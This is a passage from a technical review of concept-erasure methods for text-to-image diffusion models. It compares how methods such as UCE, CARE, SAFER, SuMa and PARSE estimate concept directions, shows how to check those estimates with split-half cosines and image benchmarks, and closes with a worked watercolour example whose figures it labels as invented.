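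When the target and retain set span fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates, *N* has no inverse. Adding a multiple γ of the identity matrix is one way to make it invertible. If there is no retain set and all vectors have length 1, a prompt then receives a fraction of the target's shift equal to its cosine with the target, so a prompt with a cosine of 0.8 receives 80 per cent. If this prompt is the only member of the retain set, it receives 59 per cent with γ = 1 and 17 per cent with γ = 0.1.

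The dot product with *N*⁻¹*c* also determines whether the erasure reaches a paraphrase of the target. If it were the same for "unclothed" and "swimwear", the edit would shift both equally, although only "unclothed" should be erased. Adding "swimwear" to the retain set can separate them, but the formula uses no other information about which prompts are harmless.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a retained prompt moves at least λ times as far as the target whenever its number is at least λ times the target's. This explains why a retain set does not always protect its members, but the condition does not always hold. If the target and retained embeddings are linearly independent and γ is zero, least squares can fit all of them exactly, and no retained prompt moves. The problem arises when the embeddings outnumber the coordinates or when the formula requires a nonzero γ.

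Zhang and colleagues' own method, Double Projections, replaces the second term of the objective with the constraint Δ*C*₀ = 0, so all embeddings in the retain set, and all combinations of them, keep exactly the same output. Yet when they erased ten objects one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image classifier recognised the other nine less often, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The results ranged from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 1.2, so chance probably explains some of the variation.

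They attribute the deviations to differences between the vectors in the retain set and those that reach the generator. The formula preserves the output for *cⱼ*, the embedding of a retained concept, but in a real prompt the generator receives something like *cⱼ* + *qⱼ*, where *qⱼ* depends on the word's position. Δ*cⱼ* = 0, so the edit changes the output by Δ*qⱼ*. Self-attention adds further differences by mixing in the other words. An edit that exactly preserves the prompts in a retain set therefore may not exactly preserve the concepts they name.

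In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers instead, which they say avoids the interference from positions. The average loss was only 0.6 points. This result fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly, because FLUX differs from Stable Diffusion in many other ways.

### The same prompts with a different eraser

Most evaluations test a finished erasure, so they measure the estimated direction and the edit together. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such evaluation, the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, to measure how robust erasures are. The paper concluded that people can easily circumvent them, which is consistent with the general observation that an erased concept can reappear when the input is unlike the prompts used to remove it. But the benchmark does not show whether the direction or the edit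 caused the failure.

To study the eraser, one has to keep the prompts fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this in part by giving UCE and Double Projections the same anchor for each object:

| Model and method | Target still recognised | Loss for other objects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| FLUX, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 |
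| FLUX, Double Projections | 1.0% | 0.6 |

(The paper's text mistakenly gives UCE's loss for other objects in FLUX as 23.9 per cent.) The choice of eraser clearly matters, but less consistently than the averages suggest. In Stable Diffusion, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56 per cent of images after erasure with UCE, and cassette players in 12 per cent. Without these two objects, the averages are 1.3 per cent for UCE and 0.8 per cent for Double Projections. Double Projections' advantage in preserving other objects is more widespread.

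Sun and colleagues argue that an edit of the form *W* + Δ does damage even when the targets are right. It changes the lengths of the vectors that make up *W* and the angles between them, as well as their directions. In a small experiment on the concept "cat", they found that halving all the weights made little difference to the pictures. Rotating the whole matrix changed the cat, while rotating each vector separately ruined the image quality. They therefore look for a matrix *P* that only rotates, and minimise

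‖*PWC*₁ − *WC*\*‖² + ‖*PWC*₀ − *WC*₀‖².

They erased 100 celebrities at once and tested the results with a face recogniser. After UCE's edit, it still identified 59 per cent of the erased celebrities, and it identified 77 per cent of those meant to stay. After a rotation fitted to this objective, the figures were 8 and 91 per cent. With their final method, which also replaces the exact matching of targets and anchors with a subspace criterion, they were 3 and 94 per cent.

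The rotation probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the methods may also differ in what they retain. Sun and colleagues add embeddings from 30,000 ordinary captions to the retain set. Without these captions, their final method left 7 per cent of the targets identifiable instead of 3 per cent, and FID on ordinary captions rose from 18.3 to 22.8. Retaining more prompts thus improved both erasure and general image quality, but barely changed recognition of the other celebrities (94.3 per cent without the captions and 94.4 per cent with them).

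### What a concept shares with its neighbours

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) keeps the eraser fixed and changes the direction, working with the values in cross-attention rather than text embeddings. It starts from AdaVD, which records the value vector of the target's name and removes the component along it. The value vector for "Snoopy" also contains features that other cartoon characters share, so erasing Snoopy with AdaVD can damage images of Mickey Mouse by removing the general look of a cartoon.

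Their method, CARE, records the values of a few concepts that should stay and stacks them as the rows of a matrix *B*. If *M* is the number of these concepts and *τ* the target's value, CARE removes the component along

*d* = (*B*ᵀ*B*/*M* + γ*I*)⁻¹ *τ*.

The inverse shrinks the parts of *τ* that are large in the retained concepts. With a very large γ, *d* has the same direction as *τ* and the method becomes AdaVD. A smaller γ protects the retained concepts more.

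In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for features unique to Snoopy and the second for the cartoon look. Snoopy is (1, 1), and every retained character contributes (0, 1). With γ = 0.5, CARE's direction is (2, 0.67). Its cosine with the first axis is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the raw vector. Projecting out CARE's direction would remove 10 per cent of another character's cartoon look, compared with 50 per cent for the raw vector. Snoopy would change from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6), which removes the features unique to him and keeps over half of the cartoon look.

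Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same form of removal as AdaVD and the same rule for when to apply it. They measured erasure by CLIP score and damage by FID:

| Measure (lower is better) | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for Snoopy (28.51 without an edit) | 20.28 | 19.42 |
| FID for Mickey | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| FID for SpongeBob | 8.56 | 7.42 |
| FID for Pikachu | 5.79 | 4.74 |
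| FID for a dog | 2.32 | 1.95 |
| FID for a legislator | 6.07 | 5.32 |

Since only the direction changed, this is good evidence that part of AdaVD's damage comes from the estimate. However, Upman and colleagues copied AdaVD's figures from earlier results instead of rerunning it, so small differences between the test runs could contribute to the improvement. Images of legislators improved by 12 per cent, almost as much as images of SpongeBob, which improved by 13 per cent. The raw vector therefore seems to contain something more general than a cartoon look, and may include the component that most prompts share.

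Protecting related concepts can also weaken the erasure of the target. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.57 to 22.55 with CARE, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD. They do not explain why Mickey was harder to remove. Much of what makes Mickey recognisable may also occur in the retained concepts, so the correction preserves it. CARE did better with artistic styles. It erased Van Gogh's style more strongly than AdaVD did and caused less damage to the styles of Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio, though slightly more to Andy Warhol's.

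### The choice of anchor

Even with an accurate direction, methods that replace a concept must also choose an anchor *c*\*, the concept to put in its place. In the formula for a weight edit, *N*⁻¹*c* determines which prompts receive the shift. The anchor does not appear in that term, but it determines the shift itself, *W*(*c*\* − *c*). A more distant anchor therefore increases the change to every affected prompt by the same factor. If *W* preserves distances and all embeddings have length 1, an anchor with a cosine of 0.2 to the target would do twice as much damage to every neighbour as one with a cosine of 0.8.

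This favours an anchor close to the target, as long as the anchor does not contain the concept. In Double Projections, the user can name several safe concepts, and the program takes the point in their span nearest to the target. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger span generally allows a smaller edit. They also cite evidence from AGE, an erasure method published in 2025, that removing a concept mainly affects a small neighbourhood of related concepts. A short retain set drawn from that neighbourhood may therefore protect most of the concepts at risk.

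Fine-tuning methods also require an anchor, and *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) describes them as highly sensitive to this reference concept, which the user sets in advance. The images do not always match the anchor after erasure. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace criterion can produce images that fall between concepts. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), erasing a concept with close relatives can shift images towards those relatives. When the method erased the alpine sea holly from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model generated flowers that looked more like neighbouring species.

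## How can the estimate be made more stable, and how can it be checked?

A prompt set can be too small, share an unwanted context, depend on one wording or miss part of the concept. Adding prompts from the same template reduces only the sampling error that comes from a small set, so the other three problems each need their own remedy.

The choice of estimator also affects sampling error. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment directions in four language models from separate halves of their data. In all 23 comparisons, the directions from the two halves agreed more closely when computed as a difference of means than as the normal of a linear classifier. The difference was statistically clear in 17 of them.

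### Learning the concept from a picture

A direction estimated from prompts that all name Van Gogh may not cover a request for "Starry Night". *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SAFER, a method that learns the concept from a reference image. SAFER uses textual inversion, which adds a new token to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts the token's vector until prompts containing it reproduce the image. It then places the token in many templates, such as "A painting of [object] inspired by the style of [token]", takes the first singular direction *b* of the text embeddings, and builds the projection *I* − *bb*ᵀ into the cross-attention weights.

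SAFER justifies using the first direction by treating each embedding as a concept part, an object part and noise, and claiming that the last two drop out of the covariance because they are independent. But independence removes only the cross terms, so the variance of the objects remains. In practice, only the first direction erased Van Gogh's style. However, the procedure doesn't centre the embeddings, so the first direction is probably close to their average, which also contains everything else the prompts share.

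The results for objects fit this explanation. SAFER erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives average recognition rates by an image classifier, with MACE, a method that trains small add-on modules, for comparison:

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |
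| SAFER | 8.2% | 8.0% | 91.1% |

SAFER handled synonyms slightly better but did more damage to the other objects.

One picture rarely covers a painter's whole style, so SAFER can add a direction for each further reference image that is similar enough to the starting one. This similarity requirement may exclude the unusual paintings that would add the most. SAFER then multiplies the projections, which removes both directions completely only if they are perpendicular. If *a* and *b* have a cosine of 0.5, applying (*I* − *aa*ᵀ)(*I* − *bb*ᵀ) to *a* leaves a component of −0.375 along *b*. Making the directions perpendicular first would avoid this remainder.

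The paper tests these steps on Monet, but only with example pictures. A direction estimated from prompts with his name failed to remove his style for the prompt "impression sunrise". A token learned from *Water Lilies* removed the style from a water-lily prompt but left traces of it for "impression sunrise". Adding more paintings removed those traces. Learning the tokens by textual inversion requires an optimisation for every reference image, although Chen and colleagues say that SAFER needs no additional training. A token learned from *Water Lilies* may represent ponds as well as Monet's brushwork. More templates cannot correct this, because they all contain the same token.

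### Several tokens for one concept

Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) found in *SuMa* that even a narrow concept such as Grumpy Cat may need several directions. They learned a token for a concept and then erased that token. Other tokens from late in the same learning run, which had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 1.0 with the erased token, also stopped producing the concept. A token learned after the erasure still produced it, and had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the earlier tokens.

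Nguyen and colleagues repeated this process and measured the cosine between each new token and its projection onto the span of the earlier ones. Once the span contained three tokens, the average cosine exceeded 0.6. Erasing three tokens together made the concept much harder to recover than erasing two.

SuMa uses these tokens to build a target subspace. It also saves an early version of each token, after 50 of 500 training steps, which tends to produce something more general, such as an ordinary cat. These early versions span a reference subspace. SuMa then fine-tunes the key and value matrices to move the outputs for the target tokens into the reference subspace, with an added term that limits changes to the outputs for the reference tokens.

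The choice of reference determines how much image quality the erasure costs. These are averages over the paper's four kinds of concept, and the unedited model has an FID of 17.0:

| Reference | FID (lower is better) | Could the concept be recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Token after 30 steps | 20.1 | Rarely |
| Token after 50 steps | 18.9 | Rarely |
| Token after 70 steps | 17.5 | Often |
| Ordinary general term, such as "cat" | 19.5 | Rarely |

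An ordinary word works almost as well as a learned reference, but leaving out the term that keeps the reference fixed raises FID from 18.9 to 20.9. Protecting nearby concepts therefore matters more than learning a special token for them. SuMa works less well on nudity, and it is slow because every round requires an erasure and a new token.

### Choosing what to erase and what to keep

A larger subspace is more likely to overlap with concepts that should stay. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduced PARSE, which searches the model's vocabulary for the concepts to erase and the concepts to retain. It puts every token into a prompt such as "a photo of [token]" and records how the prompt changes the noise prediction. It then ranks the tokens by how similar their changes are to the target's. Next, it uses CLIP to check stored images of the top candidates and drops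 any token whose images do not consistently show the target, such as "fruit" when the target is "apple". The remaining candidates form the erase set, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the retain set.

The ranking uses the root mean square of the changes, which discards their sign, so two tokens with opposite effects could rank similarly. This seems to matter little, since a version that kept the sign performed almost the same.

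PARSE works with the values in cross-attention. If the columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the retained concepts, and *E* contains the vectors to erase, PARSE computes

*E*′ = (*I* − *RR*ᵀ)*E*,

makes the columns of *E*′ perpendicular unit vectors, and applies *I* − *E*′*E*′ᵀ. Anything in the span of *R* stays unchanged. But the retain set has about 40,000 concepts on average, and their values come from text vectors with 768 coordinates. If *R* spanned them all, it would probably fill the whole space and leave nothing to erase. *R* must therefore contain only some of their directions, and how many it contains affects the balance between erasure and preservation.

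PARSE then looks for learned tokens that bring the concept back. It scales each token's value vector to length 1 and removes the parts that lie in the erase and retain spans. It adds the remainder as a new direction only if its length is above 0.6, which means more than 36 per cent of the squared length lies outside both spans. This rule limits overlap with the retained concepts but does not measure image quality at each step.

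For ordinary prompts that asked for Van Gogh's style, adding the components one after another gave these results:

| Components | Images still in the style | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 76% | 14.23 |
| Ranking by noise prediction | 20% | 15.05 |
| Ranking and image check | 6% | 14.55 |
| Both, with protection of the retain set | 3% | 14.28 |
| All, with added directions | 0% | 14.30 |

Choosing the concepts well accounts for most of the improvement, and the added directions mainly help against deliberate attempts to recover the style. Apparent errors in the paper are a reason for caution about how far the results generalise. Its figures for earlier methods on Monet match those for Van Gogh to the second decimal, and its figures for parachutes match those for garbage trucks, so at least one set in each pair is probably a copying error.

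Building the index takes about 4.9 hours on several H100 processors and is done once per model. Each erasure then takes 10.7 minutes on one processor. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that single tokens in templated prompts may not capture concepts that take several words or depend on context. They add that a linear projection may miss nonlinear structure, and that the quality of the added directions depends on how well the search finds tokens.

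The remedies leave different errors in place:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs from one template | Sampling error | Bias from the template |
| Every concept phrase in every context | Unwanted context | Bias from the concept phrase |
| SAFER's learned token | Dependence on the name | Subject and composition of the picture |
| SuMa's repeated tokens, or prototypes | Missed parts of the concept | Whatever the example images have in common |
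| PARSE's retain set, or calibration | Damage to the listed concepts | Damage to unlisted ones |

### Splitting the prompt set in half

To measure sampling error, divide the pairs into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine *c* between them. Let *v* be the direction that this kind of prompt would give in the limit, with length 1. The means of the two halves are *mv* + *p* and *mv* + *q*, where *p* and *q* are noise with squared length *sm*². In a space with many dimensions, *p*, *q* and *v* are usually almost perpendicular. The dot product of the two means is then about *m*², and each has length *m*√(1 + *s*), so

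*c* = 1/(1 + *s*).

The average of the halves is *mv* + (*p* + *q*)/2. Its noise has squared length *sm*²/2, so its cosine with *v* is

1/√(1 + *s*/2) = √(2*c*/(1 + *c*)).

A split-half cosine of 0.5 gives *s* = 1, so the full estimate has a cosine of 0.82 with the limit:

| Split-half cosine | Full estimate's cosine with the limit | Component along the limit left after projection |
|---|---|---|
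| 0.2 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 3% |

The expression under the root, 2*c*/(1 + *c*), is the expected cosine between this estimate and one from a new set of the same size. Statisticians call it the Spearman–Brown correction.

The halves must not share subjects or settings, or their noise will be correlated and *c* will be too high. For a grid of 12 subjects and 12 settings, one half can combine six subjects with six settings, and the other half can combine the other six subjects with the other six settings. This uses only 72 of the 144 pairs, but averaging them gives nearly the same error as averaging the full grid if most of the variation comes from the subjects and settings themselves.

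Said and colleagues kept all pairs on a topic in the same half and averaged the cosine over 100 random divisions. Each half had about 30 pairs, each contrasting a pleased message with an annoyed one. When they read the activation at the last token, the cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English and from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba, depending on the model. By the formula, the full estimates had cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with their limits for English but only 0.43 to 0.76 for Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba figure, a classifier still identified the sentiment in 62.5 per cent of messages, so checking that a classifier works cannot replace this test.

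A direction can also have high split-half agreement but represent the wrong property. In one model, Yoruba directions computed from averaged tokens had a split-half cosine of 0.94 at one layer, but the direction there was nearly identical to a direction for sentence length, with a cosine of 0.997.

A quicker statistic, which Braun uses for language models, is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. It overstates agreement in small sets because the mean includes the difference being compared with it. With 20 pairs and no common concept, the average cosine would still be about 0.22.

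### A second set of prompts

A second prompt set, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, can help detect bias from wording or context. Even if both sets would give the same direction with unlimited prompts, sampling error keeps the cosine between their estimated directions below 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the split-half cosine (the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the same data) as a reference when comparing two directions. This reference is somewhat too low because each direction is estimated from only half the data.

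If the sampling errors are independent, the observed cosine is approximately the cosine between the two limits multiplied by each estimate's cosine with its own limit. Suppose both sets have a split-half cosine of 0.8, so that each full estimate has a cosine of about 0.94 with its limit. If the two limits were the same, the observed cosine would be about 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.89. If the observed cosine is 0.60, the limits have a cosine of about 0.68, and adding prompts of either kind would not reduce the 47-degree angle between them.

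More wordings might, because bias from one wording becomes sampling error once the wordings themselves vary. If *k* independently written sets give directions with an average cosine of *c*, the average of those directions has a cosine of about

1/√(1 + (1/*c* − 1)/*k*)

with the direction that the wordings share. For *c* = 0.64, this is 0.80 for one set and 0.94 for four. The formula cannot detect a mistake that every writer makes. If all of them associate watercolour with flowers, flowers will remain in the average.

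Translating or paraphrasing the same prompts is a weaker test, because the second set has largely the same content. In Said and colleagues' data, directions from text translated into English and back had a median cosine of 0.76 with directions from the original text. The median was 0.34 for directions from separately written English messages that people had translated into the same language as the original text.

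### Random directions and neighbouring concepts

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares its cosines with those between random directions, which have a standard deviation of 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions. For CLIP's 768 dimensions this is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.11 is three standard deviations from zero. Two estimates of the same concept should have a much higher cosine than that.

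A more demanding baseline uses the same prompts but swaps the two prompts in each pair with probability one half, then recomputes the mean difference. This is repeated many times. With 20 pairs, and noise whose average squared length is four times that of the shared step *m*, the real mean difference would be about 1.1 times as long as *m* and a shuffled one about 0.5 times as long. If the real mean difference is not longer than the shuffled ones, the pairs show no consistent concept. A confound would also pass this test, because it is consistent across pairs too.

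Checking an estimate therefore also requires comparing it with the directions of similar concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts in three language models, using stories as examples. The study estimated the noise in each direction from two halves of the stories and compared it with the distance to the nearest other concept, measuring both by the sine of the angle. The distance was always more than 2.4 times the noise. A few dozen prompts may not separate a concept from its neighbours as clearly.

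### Comparing subspaces

Two prompt sets can give the same plane but different axes within it, so comparing their components one by one can be misleading. Principal angles compare whole subspaces instead. If the columns of *A* are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of *B* do the same for the other, then the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B* are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest is the cosine of the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is for the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on.

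Suppose three coordinates represent style, scene and lighting. One prompt set gives the span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other gives that of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. Both spans contain the style axis, but their second directions differ. This suggests keeping only the directions with small angles, because an independent prompt set reproduces them.

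The average squared cosine, here 0.625, is the fraction of its squared length that a vector in one subspace keeps, on average, when projected onto the other. For two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, it would be about 0.007. The first angle between subspaces of raw embeddings will usually be small even for unrelated concepts, so the comparison works better with pair differences. SuMa compares a token with a span, which is the special case where one subspace has a single dimension. That cosine cannot fall as the span grows, so it should be compared with the cosine for an unrelated span of the same size.

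### Testing the images

Stable vectors do not guarantee a good erasure, so the final test has to use images. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and categories of unsafe content. It tests each erased concept with prompts that name it and with five short and five long descriptions that avoid the name. To measure collateral damage, it also tests random concepts and the five concepts most similar to the erased one. A classifier checks 30 images per prompt.

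The table shows how often the requested concept appeared. It converts EMMA's erasure scores, which count images without the concept:

| Model | Erased, by name | Erased, short description | Erased, long description | Random others | Similar others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objects:** unedited | 94% | 71% | 77% | 94% | 95% |
| ESD | 10% | 32% | 38% | 88% | 75% |
| UCE | 17% | 22% | 26% | 93% | 86% |
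| MACE | 1% | 24% | 30% | 92% | 79% |
| **Art styles:** unedited | 68% | 19% | 11% | 68% | 69% |
| ESD | 2% | 7% | 5% | 31% | 20% |
| UCE | 5% | 8% | 6% | 40% | 30% |
| MACE | 4% | 12% | 7% | 62% | 58% |

After editing with MACE, the model almost never produced the erased objects when prompted by name, but it still produced them in 30 per cent of images prompted with long descriptions. The rate fell by about 15 percentage points for similar objects and by only 3 for random ones. An indirect prompt is useful only if the unedited model responds to it. For art styles, long descriptions produced the erased style in 7 per cent of images after editing, but in only 11 per cent before it. MACE had therefore removed about a third of what the descriptions could produce, compared with about 95 per cent for the name.

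The descriptions and the classifier also need checking. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four people chose the intended concept from five options for 91 per cent of the short descriptions, but for only 80 per cent of those about art styles. The object classifier's agreement with human labels fell from 0.97 on the unedited model's images to 0.68 on images from erased models. The prompts may explain some of the fall, because only the erased models' images included some made from indirect prompts. People should still label a sample of the edited images.

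### A worked case: watercolour

Suppose someone wants to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing watercolours while keeping other kinds of painting. They first write down the criteria for success, which here are that the edit must cut watercolours by at least 75 per cent for both named and indirect requests, and that no neighbouring medium may lose more than 5 percentage points.

Four people each write a prompt set with 12 subjects and 12 settings of their own. One uses "a watercolour painting of", another "painted in watercolour", another "an aquarelle of", and the fourth describes thin, transparent washes on damp paper. Each negative prompt replaces the watercolour phrase with one of about the same length for another medium, such as oil, acrylic or charcoal. None of the prompts mention ink wash or gouache, so these can be used as tests later.

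The project reads the end-of-text vectors and computes a mean difference for each of the four prompt sets. If the split-half cosines are all about 0.9, sampling error is small, since each estimate has a cosine of about 0.97 with the direction that unlimited prompts of the same kind would give. But if the average cosine between the four directions is 0.64, the wording still has a large effect. The project then uses the average of the four, which has an estimated cosine of 0.94 with what they share, compared with 0.80 for a single set. It also computes directions for ink wash and sentence length. If ink wash has a cosine of 0.4 with watercolour, projecting out the watercolour direction will remove 16 per cent of the ink-wash component. If watercolour has a high cosine with sentence length, the prompts would need to be rewritten.

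To check the edit's effect on images, someone who has not seen the prompt sets writes 20 indirect descriptions of watercolours. They can adapt Wei and colleagues' instruction for art styles by describing a photo as if reimagined in watercolour, in one vivid sentence, without naming the medium. The project team keeps the descriptions that people recognise as watercolour and that lead the unedited model to produce a watercolour at least half the time. The team then generates images from the same starting noise before and after the edit. As a control, they also project out an unrelated direction, such as morning minus evening.

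Suppose that the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Request | Unedited | "A watercolour painting of" only | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour, by name | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Watercolour, indirect descriptions | 60% | 38% | 14% |
| Ink wash | 85% | 77% | 76% |
| Oil painting | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The direction from a single wording fails because it reduces watercolours by only 37 per cent when prompts describe them indirectly. The direction averaged over four sets reduces them by 77 per cent, but ink wash loses 9 points, so this direction is not yet fit for the erasure either. The project can add ink wash to a retain set and repeat the tests. The repeated tests need new descriptions, and should use gouache instead of ink wash as the neighbouring style, because the earlier results have influenced the edit.
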